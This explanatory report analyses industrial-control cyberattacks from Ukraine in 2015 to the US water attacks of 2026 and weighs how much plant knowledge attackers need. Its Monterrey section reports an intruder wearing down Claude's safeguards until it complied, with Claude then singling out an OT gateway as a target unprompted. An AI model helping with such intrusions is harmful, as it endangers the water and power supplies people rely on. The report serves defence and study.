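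Mandiant could not recover the commands but infers from the outage that they opened breakers. If so, the control software translated the intruders' instructions into protocol messages, as in 2015, but this time the instructions came from a prepared list. The intruders had to know how to write instructions that this control product would accept, but they did not have to write their own protocol software. The victim was running a version of the product that its manufacturer no longer supported.

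The first known trace of the intruders dates from June 2022, about four months before the outage. They may have had access to the control system for up to three of those months. Proska and colleagues estimate from the date on one recovered file that the intruders could have developed the part of the attack that affected the grid in as little as two months, and that it may have been ready about three weeks before the outage. The attack came on the first day of a wave of missile strikes whose targets included the victim's city, but the investigators lacked the evidence to say the two were coordinated.

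Mandiant confirms an unplanned outage but does not report how many customers it affected, how long it lasted or how the victim restored power. The Record's *Ukraine energy facility took unique Sandworm hit on day of missile strikes* (2023) calls the outage "temporary". The size of the effect is therefore unknown, which prevents a full comparison between the 2022 attack and the earlier ones.

### Poland, 2025: lost contact, but no blackout

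On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, which the national computer emergency team published a month later, calls the attacks purely destructive and compares them to arson.

At the farms, the intruders damaged equipment in the substations that connect each site to the grid. The grid companies could no longer communicate with the farms or control them remotely. The farms kept generating because the damaged controllers handled remote supervision and did not run the turbines or solar panels. The national grid also remained stable. CERT Polska notes that the intruders had enough access to put generation at risk, but according to analyses, the grid would have stayed stable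 even if all 30 sites had stopped.

The intruders got far with very little specialised knowledge. Many of the devices still had passwords set by the factory or the installer. Much of the damage seems to have come from automated tools that worked through a site's devices one after another and stopped at the first failed attempt. People who understood the substation would probably have chosen devices by their function instead.

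In two cases, the intruders also disabled protective relays, which the Kyiv intruders had failed to do nine years earlier, but generation continued. There is no sign that these intruders had any further plan for the relays, and the cases illustrate that disabling a relay is far from enough to damage a transformer.

At the large heat plant, the intruders tried to erase data on the organisation's ordinary computers rather than attack its control systems. Security software stopped the erasing program on more than 100 machines, and a second attempt that day also failed. Someone had been inside the plant's network months earlier, as early as March 2025, and was particularly interested in its industrial automation, though CERT Polska could not fully confirm that this was the same intruder.

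According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, a senior minister said at the time that the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. The official report does not support this claim. It describes a failed attempt to destroy data at a plant that supplies heat to that many customers, and no threat to the stability of the electricity supply.

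In the Polish attack, the intruders used a different erasing program at the manufacturing company. CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote part of it, because it contained nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. The code overwrote only some of each file, apparently to save time, but its method was slower than overwriting everything. If CERT Polska is right, the model provided mediocre help with general programming and no knowledge of how a plant works.

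### The heat plant that stopped

In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* revealed that the intruders had also reached a smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people. There they did stop part of the process. A steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water shut down, and the plant could no longer produce heat and electricity together, but customers did not lose heat or electricity.

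The intruder had reached the heat plant from one of the wind farms, over a private mobile network that grid companies use to communicate with remote sites. The network's members had tended to treat it as safe. The first traces in the plant's own network date from 18 December, so the intruder spent 11 days preparing there. On the morning of the attack, the intruder stopped several controllers and, according to staff, set passwords on them to lock staff out.

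Staff began recovery at about 7:30, roughly half an hour after the process stopped and while the intruder was still in the network. They reset the controllers to their factory state and loaded backup copies of the programs. This kept the outage short but wiped the controllers' logs. As at the Saudi refinery that Triton hit, the first explanation was innocent. A contractor was doing maintenance that day, and the plant reported that the contractor had probably caused the stoppage by mistake. CERT Polska investigated only because it knew about the other attacks.

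The intruder's knowledge also had gaps. Attempts to reach some of the motor drives failed, most likely because the intruder had not studied them properly. Near the end, the intruder opened the plant's SCADA page, probably to see what the attack had achieved. This may mean that the intruder could not confidently predict the effect.

### Restoring power by hand

Breakers that an intruder opens are normally undamaged, so restoring power means closing them again. If dispatchers cannot trust their screens, they can disconnect remote control and send crews to the substations. The crews check the equipment and close the breakers by hand, in the order dispatchers give them by telephone or radio. An intruder on the network can slow this work but cannot reopen the breakers once remote control is disconnected.

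The Ukrainian companies ended the 2015 blackout within hours by sending crews to operate the substations manually, despite the intruders' efforts to delay them. ICS-CERT found that the companies had no plan for a control system being used against them, but their experience of running their networks by hand allowed them to recover quickly. The intruders had broken the links to the substations, so even a repaired control room could not have reconnected customers remotely, but this mattered much less for crews who were already on their way there.

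This kind of procedure protects the grid even when the attacker knows about it. The 2015 intruders seem to have expected staff to improvise, and in at least one company they knocked out the internal telephone system linking the head office with regional offices and substations. They could lengthen the outage by making coordination harder, but to prevent restoration altogether they would have had to damage the equipment that crews were going to switch back on.

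Manual switching restores power before a company's operations return to normal. When ICS-CERT updated its alert in March 2016, more than two months after the blackout, all three companies were still operating under constraints. Neither technicians on site nor the manufacturer could repair the corrupted communication devices, so the companies had to replace them. Until then, people had to do the network's work in person.

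Some grids would take longer to recover. ICS-CERT warned that American infrastructure generally relies more on automation. A company that has cut its field staff may also have too few people to send. Distance and weather can add to the delay. The Polish attack took place during a snowstorm and targeted farms whose substations are normally unstaffed. If the intruders had disconnected the farms, crews would have had to reach about 30 scattered sites. The grid could have done without that power in the meantime, but reconnecting the farms would have taken longer than restoring power in Kyiv did.

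### Did attackers need less knowledge each time?

Some people who follow these attacks think the attacks have required steadily less knowledge over time. Proska and colleagues make the best case for this. They think the intruders in 2022 probably needed less time and fewer resources because they used the victim's own software, and that the same group could quickly develop similar attacks on other control products.

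| Attack | What supplied the knowledge | Known preparation | Effect on supply | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | People who had learned three companies' control systems | More than six months | About 225,000 customers lost power | Up to six hours, by hand |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | Software with built-in protocol knowledge | Unclear | About 200 megawatts lost (weak source) | About an hour, by hand |
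| Ukraine, October 2022 | The victim's own control software | About four months, perhaps two for the grid component | Outage of unknown size | "Temporary"; method unknown |
| Polish wind and solar farms, December 2025 | Unchanged passwords and familiarity with common devices | At least three weeks at some sites | None; grid companies lost contact and remote control | Not needed for supply |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, December 2025 | Access through a wind farm and a week's study of the network | 11 days | None; turbine and water treatment stopped | Brief, from backups |

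The need for protocol knowledge rose and then fell across these attacks, rather than declining steadily. In 2015, the attackers used the operators' own software, which handled the protocols for them. The 2016 attack took more specialised knowledge because its makers had to build the protocols into their own program. In 2022, the intruders again relied on the victim's software.

The preparation times are hard to compare because Mandiant's estimate of two months for 2022 covers only the part of the attack that affected the grid, whereas the figure for 2015 covers the whole intrusion. Measured from the first known trace, the 2022 attack took about four months for one organisation. The 2015 campaign took about nine months for three organisations, or three months each if the intruders had worked on them in turn. They probably worked on them in parallel, so this comparison is crude, but it gives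 no clear sign that the 2022 attack was faster.

The attackers may instead have attempted less. Proska and colleagues note that the attacks attributed to Russian military intelligence became narrower over time. The 2015 and 2016 attacks each combined several kinds of disruption inside the control system. In 2022, the intruders apparently did nothing there except send commands to the substations. Mandiant thinks the quicker pace of wartime operations probably explains the change. An attacker who no longer tries to damage relays doesn't need to understand them, so the task becomes easier even if the methods haven't improved.

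Experience may also explain some of the speed. Analysts attribute all three Ukrainian blackouts to Sandworm, which by 2022 had been studying the country's grid for at least seven years, so its pace is little guide to how fast a newcomer could work. The Polish attack does not simply continue this series, because it appears to come from a different attacker. CERT Polska found that the attack's infrastructure overlapped with that of another Russian group, and The Record reports that a formal attribution in July 2026 named Russia's Federal Security Service.

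The evidence suggests that the domain knowledge needed to cause physical damage has not declined. The one apparent attempt to damage grid equipment, in 2016, was also the most specialised attack, and it failed. No later attack in the series came closer. The evidence for a decline is stronger for disruption alone. The Polish intruders broke equipment at 30 sites using unchanged passwords and partly automated tools, and they reached a turbine in 11 days.

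The turbine is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that intruders' lack of plant knowledge still protects a site. The intruder needed only to recognise the controllers and know how to stop them. The turbine then presumably shut down because its engineers had designed it to do so when its controller stopped.

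## Simple attacks on exposed equipment since 2023

The intruder who stopped the Polish turbine had spent 11 days in the plant's network. Many attackers since 2023 seem to have prepared even less. They looked for poorly protected controllers connected to the internet, and often seem to have known nothing about the plants that used them.

These incidents differ greatly in seriousness, though news reports often describe them all as hacks of the water or power supply. Some attackers only deface a screen, replacing the operators' usual display with a slogan. Losing a reading is worse because staff can no longer see a level or a pressure, though the process may keep running. A service outage leaves customers without water, heat or power. If equipment is damaged, someone has to repair or replace it before the plant can run normally again.

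### A slogan on a screen in Pennsylvania

In late 2023, a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers broke into a controller at a water pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and made the equipment display anti-Israel messages (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). The US government links the group to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The controller came from an Israeli manufacturer, and the group attacked the same make in the United States, Britain, Israel and Ireland, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). The group apparently chose its targets by who made the controller, not by what the controller did.

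The attack caused no major disruption. Staff had to run the facility by hand, according to a 2024 news report republished on techyes, a weak source. FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), written with six other US agencies, counts at least 75 compromised devices in the wider campaign and reports that the intruders did more than display messages. They also replaced the controllers' programs with their own. A pump whose controller has lost its program may stop, so an intruder who only wants to display a message can interrupt a service by accident. Investigators were still finding the malicious code in 2026, which suggests that some owners had never restored the original programs.

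According to the same news report, hackers from Russia caused an overflow at a water facility in Texas in January 2024, but no customers lost service. The intruders may have intended the overflow, but someone who changes settings at random can also cause one by leaving a pump running.

### Lost heating in Lviv and an open valve in Norway

In January 2024, more than 600 apartment buildings in the Ukrainian city of Lviv lost heating in freezing weather for nearly two days while staff fixed the heating system. Dragos, which analysed the malware used in the attack, reported that the intruders had made the heating company's controllers give false measurements, which caused the system to malfunction. Dragos found no attempt to destroy the controllers.

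This attack was less simple than the others. The intruders had software written for the purpose, and they had probably entered the company's network about nine months earlier. They also needed protocol knowledge, although the protocol was common and publicly documented. They may not have needed much process knowledge. Anyone might expect a heating system with false readings to work badly, but predicting which buildings will go cold and for how long takes far more understanding. It isn't known how long the intruders expected the outage to last.

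In April 2025, someone remotely opened a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, in western Norway. The dam released roughly 500 extra litres a second for about four hours, until staff noticed and closed the valve. Nobody was hurt and nothing broke, because the river could carry many times that flow. The head of Norway's security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers and said such operations aim to spread fear.

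The intruder chose a physical effect in a narrow sense, since opening a valve predictably lets water out. The effect downstream depended on the river, and a control screen does not normally show how much water a riverbed can hold. The intruder may not have known that the release was harmless, or may not have cared.

### The American water attacks of 2026

The United States and Iran went to war on 28 February 2026. By March, according to the FBI and its partners, an Iranian-affiliated group was disrupting controllers at American water, energy and local government sites. The largest wave came at the end of July, when attackers hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota in two days.

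In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, staff arrived on the Monday morning to find that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. The mayor, Nate George, said staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant within about 90 minutes. McLaughlin reports that this took a couple of hours and that workers took manual control of the pump. In the meantime, the city asked residents to save water and supplied them from its water tower.

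A water tower gives staff time to recover from an outage. The invented town's tank holds 400 cubic metres when the pump stops at the 4-metre mark, enough for about 13 hours at average demand. A 90-minute outage would lower the level only slightly, but it could be serious in a system with no storage or during a fire.

Plymouth, a city of about 80,000 people, lost the use of devices that report water levels, pressure and pump operation. Crews kept the system running, and the city restored communications by Tuesday afternoon (Stengle and Tucker, 2026, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*). Water levels and quality did not change. Maple Plain declared a local emergency on 27 July and ended it two days later (City of Maple Plain, 2026). Its staff had switched to contingency procedures when some automatic controls failed, and customers never lost water.

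Some places outside Minnesota fared worse. Clayton County, near Atlanta, briefly told residents to boil their water after a pumping station failed overnight. The FBI and US Environmental Protection Agency's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) records incidents in at least seven states, with effects including flooding and loss of pressure. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes, so an intruder who only stops a pump can create a health risk without intending to. CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, reported boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations".

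The number of targets overstates the harm. CISA later counted more than 100 water systems targeted in July, in at least 12 states, but said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. "Significant" is a matter of judgement, and residents affected by a flood might disagree. Minnesota's IT agency also said that it called a community "impacted" if investigators had confirmed malicious activity there, whether or not anyone had lost water.

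### The same attack with different results

The FBI and EPA found that the July intruders had locked staff out of controllers and cut the controllers off from the rest of the system. The consequences varied by site, depending on the model of controller, whether it monitored equipment or ran it, what that equipment did, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. An intruder who knew only the device would have known the model. Knowing the controller's role and what the equipment did would have required knowledge of the plant, and knowing whether staff could switch to manual operation would have required knowledge of operator procedures.

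This is probably why Plymouth lost readings while Braham lost its treatment plant. There is no sign that the attackers wanted different results in the two cities. George told McLaughlin, "It's not Braham in particular that's being targeted", and said the attackers were after vulnerable technology. Kurt Gaudette, head of intelligence at Dragos, described the targets in Minnesota as "very low-hanging fruit".

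The attackers could also reuse an attack on other victims. Outside contractors had set up similar networks for several victims, and the agencies warn that an attacker who succeeds against one customer may succeed against others. When one contractor serves many small towns, a whole region can be vulnerable to the same attack. Green and colleagues had acknowledged the possibility of such repeatable attacks in 2017.

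At around the same time, an attack in Britain caused a longer stoppage, shutting down a power plant for four days. The Telegraph reported that Iran had backed the hackers. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) relays the newspaper's report that the attack did not affect the country's wider power supply. It also cites Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi, who had "medium confidence" that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents, but noted that the devices involved were still unknown. Without that information, the length of the shutdown is weak evidence of what the intruders understood. The plant may have stayed shut because of damage, or because its owner wanted to check everything before restarting.

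### An intrusion that took more understanding

One group of incidents suggests that some attackers know more than the device. In an update of 22 July, days before the Minnesota attacks, the FBI and its partners reported that Iranian-affiliated intruders had copied programs from victims' controllers and altered some of them. At one American site, the altered program kept the equipment working but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. The agencies also found changes that disabled shutdowns and alarms, so a system could become unsafe without alerting staff.

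To make such a change, an intruder has to find the relevant part of a program and leave the rest working. That takes some knowledge of the plant, which the intruder may be able to get from the program itself if engineers have given its parts readable names. The intruders also used the manufacturers' own engineering software, which would have saved them much of the work of learning protocols. The victim's control software did the same for the attackers in Ukraine in 2022.

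It is harder to tell whether the intruders knew what would happen next. As with Triton, the change would have done no harm by itself. The agencies report no accident at the site, but they do report disruption and financial loss in a few cases across the wider campaign. The intruders may have been preparing for something worse or removing whatever looked important.

These incidents are the best evidence from the period that attackers are trying to learn about particular plants. They also show that an exposed controller can give attackers both access and some of the knowledge they need to misuse it. The agencies do not mention AI in their accounts of the incidents.

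### The August warning about AI

The US agencies first drew attention to AI in a separate warning on 19 August, when the National Security Agency (NSA) announced that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against one manufacturer's industrial controllers in the United States (NSA, 2026). Four other agencies, including CISA and the FBI, co-authored the full advisory, NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat* (2026).

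The agencies describe AI's role as writing and revising code. They say attackers used AI and public information about the controllers to generate "exploitation scripts", short programs that take advantage of a device's weaknesses. The scripts were meant to gain access, obtain credentials and stop devices from working, among other things. Attackers disguised them as ordinary monitoring tools and used AI to improve them quickly. The agencies conclude that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to produce working tools of this kind.

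They give no figure for the time saved and do not explain how they recognised the scripts as AI-generated. An intelligence agency may have good reasons to withhold both, but outsiders cannot check the claim or tell whether the attackers were beginners or specialists using AI to write scripts faster.

The scripts also relied on existing open-source software for communicating with the controllers. Much of the protocol knowledge was therefore already built into that software, as Langner had predicted, and AI helped the attackers use it. This saves considerable work for someone who cannot program, but less for groups that had already spent years attacking industrial equipment.

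The agencies describe attackers reading data from controllers to learn about their targets, and judge that the attackers were probably preparing to cause disruption later. They do not say whether a person or a model interpreted the data, which is the step where the stranger at the town's tank got stuck, and they do not credit AI with understanding any plant. The advisory lists possible consequences, such as safety incidents and damaged equipment, but reports no physical effect from the AI-generated scripts.

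### Did AI play a part in the water attacks?

The official documents don't support a firm link between the August warning and the Minnesota attacks three weeks earlier. Sabin writes that the device in the warning had played a key role in the attacks on water systems, but on 30 July the FBI and EPA said that the FBI had seen the July lockouts only on controllers from a different manufacturer. The earlier Iranian-affiliated campaign did include the make named in the August warning, so the same people may have been involved in both. But the August advisory does not identify the attackers or connect them with the disruptions at water utilities.

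As of October 2026, nobody had publicly attributed the disruptions in at least seven states or the British shutdown to AI, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. Investigators had linked a commercial AI model to an intrusion at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, but found no evidence that the attacker had reached the utility's control systems.

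By the end of July, US intelligence agencies had assessed that Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks, but they had not reached a definitive conclusion. State investigators had not determined whether one culprit was responsible for all the attacks. In November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress in written testimony that Iranian state groups and pro-Iranian criminals had targeted American infrastructure since the war began, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems*. Press accounts of his testimony mention no role for AI.

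AI could have helped without anyone noticing, since a script that a model wrote may leave no trace on a controller. Mueller told Sabin that attackers once had to obtain a device or study its manuals closely before they could target it successfully, and other specialists Sabin interviewed thought AI was reducing the time and expertise required. The 2026 campaign covered several makes of controller, while the 2023 campaign had concentrated on one. AI could explain the wider range by making unfamiliar devices easier to learn, but so could the group's having more than two years of additional practice and a war to fight. The July attacks required so little knowledge that AI could have added little, except perhaps the speed to reach more sites.

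### What an intruder can do without knowing the plant

The last column of this table is inferred from the results, as the intruders have not explained what they knew.

| Incident | Result | Duration | What staff did | What the intruder apparently did not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliquippa, 2023 | Defaced screen | Unclear | Ran the facility by hand | What the controller did |
| Lviv, 2024 | Service outage | Nearly two days | Corrected the heating system | How long the heating would be off |
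| Bremanger dam, 2025 | Extra water released, no damage | About four hours | Closed the valve | That the river could carry the water |
| Braham, 2026 | Treatment plant stopped, water supplied from the tower | About 90 minutes | Restored a backup and took manual control | That the tower could supply the town |
| Plymouth, 2026 | Lost readings | A day or two | Kept running the system | That crews could manage without the readings |
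| British power plant, 2026 | Plant shut down, no effect on wider supply | Four days | Unclear | Unclear |

Where protection is weak, an intruder can interrupt a service without plant knowledge, because the controllers already operate the physical equipment. Stopping a controller that runs a pump, for example, will often stop the pump, even if the intruder didn't know the pump existed. An attacker who tries this at a hundred sites will probably interrupt service at a few of them, which may be enough for someone who wants headlines. Alex Orleans, of the security company Sublime Security, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Iran seemed to be seeking psychological effects more than outright destruction.

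If the attackers weren't trying to break equipment, its survival does not show that they lacked the knowledge to break it. According to Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), Mullin described past Iranian attacks as localised, with "minimal damage to poorly protected" industrial facilities. This is a fair description of the results, but it does not show what the same groups could do with a specific target and a reason to destroy it. Only the altered safety programs offer evidence on that question, and nobody has published what the intruders who altered them meant to do next.

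## The Monterrey water utility: an intruder whose AI recognised the control system

In their August warning, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA credited AI with writing code but not with understanding any plant. An intrusion seven months earlier, in January 2026, offers some evidence about whether AI can understand one. Someone broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey metropolitan area in Mexico, using Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, for much of the technical work. While surveying the network, Claude found software that links the office to the control system, recognised what it was and recommended it as a target. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the intruder had shown no earlier interest in operational technology. The attempt to get in failed.

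### The intruder's own records

At Monterrey, investigators could read the intruder's requests and what the model did in response, whereas analysts of Stuxnet and Triton had to infer what the makers knew, mostly from the finished software. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, was looking for traces of recent attacks when it found publicly accessible material online. The material included long conversations with Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Gambit published its first account in February and a technical report in April. It also asked Dragos to study the material on the water utility. Dragos examined more than 350 artifacts, mostly AI-written scripts, and published its findings in May.

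The utility was one of many victims of a campaign that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Gambit says the intruder took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* lists nine government agencies as victims, while Dragos counts 11 government organisations as well as the utility. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that its systems had been breached. The water utility did not immediately comment, so the public account of what happened there comes mainly from the intruder's files and cannot be checked against anything from the utility.

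The files are good evidence of what the intruder asked but weaker evidence of what the intruder knew. They also come from someone careless enough to leave them exposed. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the same carelessness in a later campaign that affected water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. Those attackers also relied on language models and left a server open, which let researchers see how they worked. More careful intruders may be using AI with more skill, but their conversations are much less likely to turn up.

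Nobody has publicly identified the Monterrey intruder. Dragos found no overlap with any group it tracks, and Gambit's researchers don't believe a foreign government was involved. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* notes that the intruder consistently used Spanish. Some secondary accounts are unreliable. Expert Insights' *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026) puts the breach in late 2024 and says Dragos attributed it to a named group. It also describes Claude as a reference work the intruder consulted about industrial systems, and says Claude supplied no attack tools. Dragos gives a different date, names no group and describes Claude as the main technical executor.

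### From the office network to the gateway

The intruder used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write, test and revise the software for it, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to process the stolen data and produce reports in Spanish. Most of the techniques were already public, and Dragos did not consider them sophisticated. It was more concerned about the speed. Claude fixed the software whenever something failed, and did in hours what would traditionally have taken days or weeks. That comparison is a specialist's estimate, since nobody timed a human team on the same network.

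Once inside the office network, the intruder told Claude to gather information about it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which is software that passes data between control equipment and office computers. The same server had a platform for monitoring and controlling the equipment. Although the intruder's instructions had not mentioned OT, Claude recognised the gateway as a sign that the control system was probably close by, and rated it a valuable target because the utility was critical infrastructure. Dragos says this took hours from when the intruder gained access to an office network, and that a person mapping the network by hand would usually need considerably longer.

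Claude then read the vendor's documentation and other public material, and tried to enter the gateway but failed. The intruder went back to stealing data elsewhere. SecurityWeek reports that Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had accessed any control system or gained a view of the utility's industrial operations.

An ordinary security measure stopped the intruder before a lack of knowledge about the waterworks could matter. A software bug likewise stopped Triton's makers at the Saudi refinery. Neither failure gives much evidence of whether the intruders could have produced a chosen effect if they had got further.

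### What Claude supplied

Claude mostly contributed knowledge about a type of product. It recognised or inferred that this software connects offices to industrial equipment, and it found the manuals. This is close to protocol knowledge, but there is no sign that Claude exchanged any messages with an industrial device. If it had got in, it might not have needed to know the protocols, because this kind of software handles communication with the equipment, as the Ukrainian companies' control software did for the intruders in 2015.

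Claude also supplied a little plant knowledge by showing that the utility had a gateway and where it was in the office network. An intruder needs to know this to reach the controllers, but it is a very small part of what there is to know about a site. Nothing in the published findings suggests that Claude learned which pumps or valves the utility had, how engineers had labelled them or what the settings were.

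The findings contain no sign of process knowledge. Claude did not learn how the water level or pressure at Monterrey responds to a change. There is also no sign that it learned operator procedure, such as who watches the alarms at night or how quickly a crew can reach a pumping station.

Suppose an intruder in the invented town's billing office asks a model to list the computers on the network. The model lists them and identifies one that collects readings from the water tank. The intruder now knows that there is a tank and which computer is connected to it. The stranger in the earlier example had got further, to the values in the PLC, but still couldn't tell whether 310 was a depth or a temperature.

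Recognising the gateway probably didn't require rare expertise either. A person who saw the product's name could have looked it up and read the same manuals. But an intruder after tax records has little reason to investigate an unfamiliar server at a water company, and could easily have scrolled past it. Claude looked up the product without the intruder having to think of doing so.

Dragos' *AI in the Breach* says that the intruder "did not demonstrate meaningful knowledge" of OT. On its page offering the full report, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, Dragos states that the intruder had no such knowledge and that "The AI provided it." The first, more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the intruder could have known about gateways without mentioning them. However, someone with experience of OT would probably have given Claude more direction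 when it found one.

### The responses of OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies banned the accounts involved. In February, after Gambit's first publication, an Anthropic representative told reporters that the company had investigated the claims and disrupted the activity. The representative said that the intruder had kept testing Claude until its safeguards failed, and that Claude still refused some requests after that. Gambit's transcripts show that before the safeguards failed, Claude had objected that someone doing authorised security work would have no need to hide what they had done. The intruder then changed approach, and Claude complied. Anthropic also said that it uses examples of misuse to improve Claude, and that its newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, included "probes" that could disrupt misuse.

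Gambit said the intruder asked ChatGPT for advice when Claude ran into problems, including on how to move through a network. OpenAI replied in February that its tools had refused requests that broke its rules. In May, it told Infosecurity Magazine (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*) that the intruder had carried out the campaign with other companies' models, while using GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise material from the compromised systems. It called such analysis "inherently dual use", meaning that defenders need it too. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI's models refused to help with the break-ins but summarised the results.

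Neither company's published statements mention the gateway. Anthropic commented more than two months before Dragos published its findings about OT, and Infosecurity Magazine asked Anthropic for further comment in May but printed none. The omission matters because the intruder never asked Claude to find industrial equipment, so a safeguard that checked only users' requests for industrial topics would not have detected Claude singling out the gateway. Detecting that step would have required checking what Claude proposed.

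### More intruders who notice control systems

The first of Dragos's two conclusions from the case is that AI has made OT more visible to intruders already inside an office network. Dragos points out that far more intruders know how to attack IT than OT, so a model that draws IT intruders' attention to control systems could greatly increase the number of people who try to enter them.

Monterrey supports this conclusion, though it is a single case. The size of the effect also depends on what intruders want. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 intruders a year get into utilities' office networks and that 20 of them, all interested in OT, would recognise a gateway. If models raise that number to 500, then 25 times as many intruders know that a control system is nearby. But if only one in a hundred of the additional 480 wants to act on that knowledge, the number who pose a deliberate threat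 rises from 20 to about 25. The Monterrey intruder tried one gateway, failed and returned to stealing data, so may not have been very interested in the water supply.

Assante and Lee warned that intruders who don't intend to harm a plant can still do so by accident. A model that leads data thieves towards control equipment would make such accidents more likely, particularly if it also sends the commands.

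WaterISAC, which shares threat information among water utilities, concludes in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) that AI significantly shortens the time between a break-in and a "potential operational impact". The Monterrey case supports only part of this. Claude shortened the time it took to find a possible way towards the control system, but the intruder never got through, so nobody knows how long the remaining work would have taken. That work took 11 days at the smaller Polish heat plant and months in Ukraine.

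Dragos also has a commercial interest in the first conclusion, because it sells products and services for monitoring and defending OT. On a second page promoting the report, also titled *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, the company calls the case the "first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment" and invites readers to see its platform in action. "Attempted attack" would be more accurate. Dragos argues that measures to keep intruders out are increasingly insufficient without monitoring inside the control network. Such measures were enough at Monterrey, though the advice may still be good. Gambit had a commercial interest too, and released its first findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding.

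### Did the models add nothing new?

Dragos's second conclusion is that current AI models "do not provide novel ICS or OT-specific capabilities" (ICS stands for industrial control systems). This is more reassuring than its first conclusion and supports its sales pitch less. It seems right for the Monterrey intrusion, in which Claude used public techniques against an office network and drew on public documentation about a commercial product.

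The Monterrey case does not support that conclusion as a claim about what the models could do. Claude never reached a controller, so it had no readings to interpret or process to disturb. The case therefore does not establish whether Claude would have worked out that 310 was a depth in centimetres, or what it would have done next. Dragos was also writing in May about models the intruder had used the previous winter, and such conclusions can go out of date quickly.

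Dragos says its view also draws on other investigations, including one into ZionSiphon, malware meant to disrupt desalination plants in Israel. The security company Darktrace published an analysis of it in April 2026. In Dragos' *ZionSiphon*, the malware analyst Jimmy Wylie dismissed it as a poor attempt to produce OT malware with a language model. The code was broken, and it searched for desalination software under nonexistent names that a model had probably made up. Wylie thought a working version would take months of research into desalination and the specific plant, and probably an intrusion there to collect information. Nozomi Networks' *ZionSiphon* agrees that the code lacked "domain awareness" and posed no credible threat to real plants.

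ZionSiphon is better evidence than Monterrey about process knowledge, because its author at least tried to produce a physical effect. It fits the argument of Green and colleagues that an attacker has to learn each site separately, since a model cannot supply details of a plant that was not in its training data. But nobody has said which model the author used or how well they used it, and the invented names suggest that the model had no information from a real plant. At Monterrey, Claude examined a real network and identified the gateway correctly. Neither case shows what a model would infer from a plant's own drawings, logs and controller programs if an intruder supplied them.

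The word "novel" is also a problem, because an intruder who knows nothing about OT gains a great deal from a model that can explain what every control engineer already knows. Dragos partly accepts this, since it expects intruders to need less OT knowledge as models get better at interpreting industrial protocols and software. Its second conclusion could therefore hold even if attackers needed much less expertise.

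Ari Ben Am, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute in Washington, thinks the need for domain knowledge has already fallen. He told Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that attackers "no longer need specialized operational technology and industrial control system knowledge". The Monterrey case supports him on finding a control system from an office network, but not on producing a chosen effect, because the intruder never had the chance to try. The closest evidence on producing effects comes from laboratory exercises in which models did reach controllers.

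## CritBench: what language models know about electrical substations

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026), a study from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany, examines what language models do once they can reach industrial devices. It tests five models on 81 tasks about electrical substations. Some tasks involve interpreting documents and recordings, and others involve operating simulated devices. The results help distinguish what models know about substations from what they can do with the equipment.

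### Files, recordings and simulated devices

In a digital substation, protective relays, sensors and breakers exchange readings and commands over a computer network. CritBench covers substations that follow IEC 61850, an international standard that defines protocols and the names engineers use for common functions. Unlike the bare numbers in the invented town's PLC, a value in a device that follows the standard has a name anyone can look up. Some plant knowledge is therefore public, although the standard doesn't specify which town a particular breaker supplies.

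Thirty of the tasks are about configuration files, which describe a substation's layout, equipment and network. KIT used files from real hardware. Another 30 are about recorded network traffic. In both groups, the model submits a written answer, and a program compares it with the correct one.

In the remaining 21 tasks, which are live, the model connects to a simulated device and has to find something out about it or change its state. The program scores a change by checking the device itself rather than relying on the model's account of what it did. Some tasks give partial credit.

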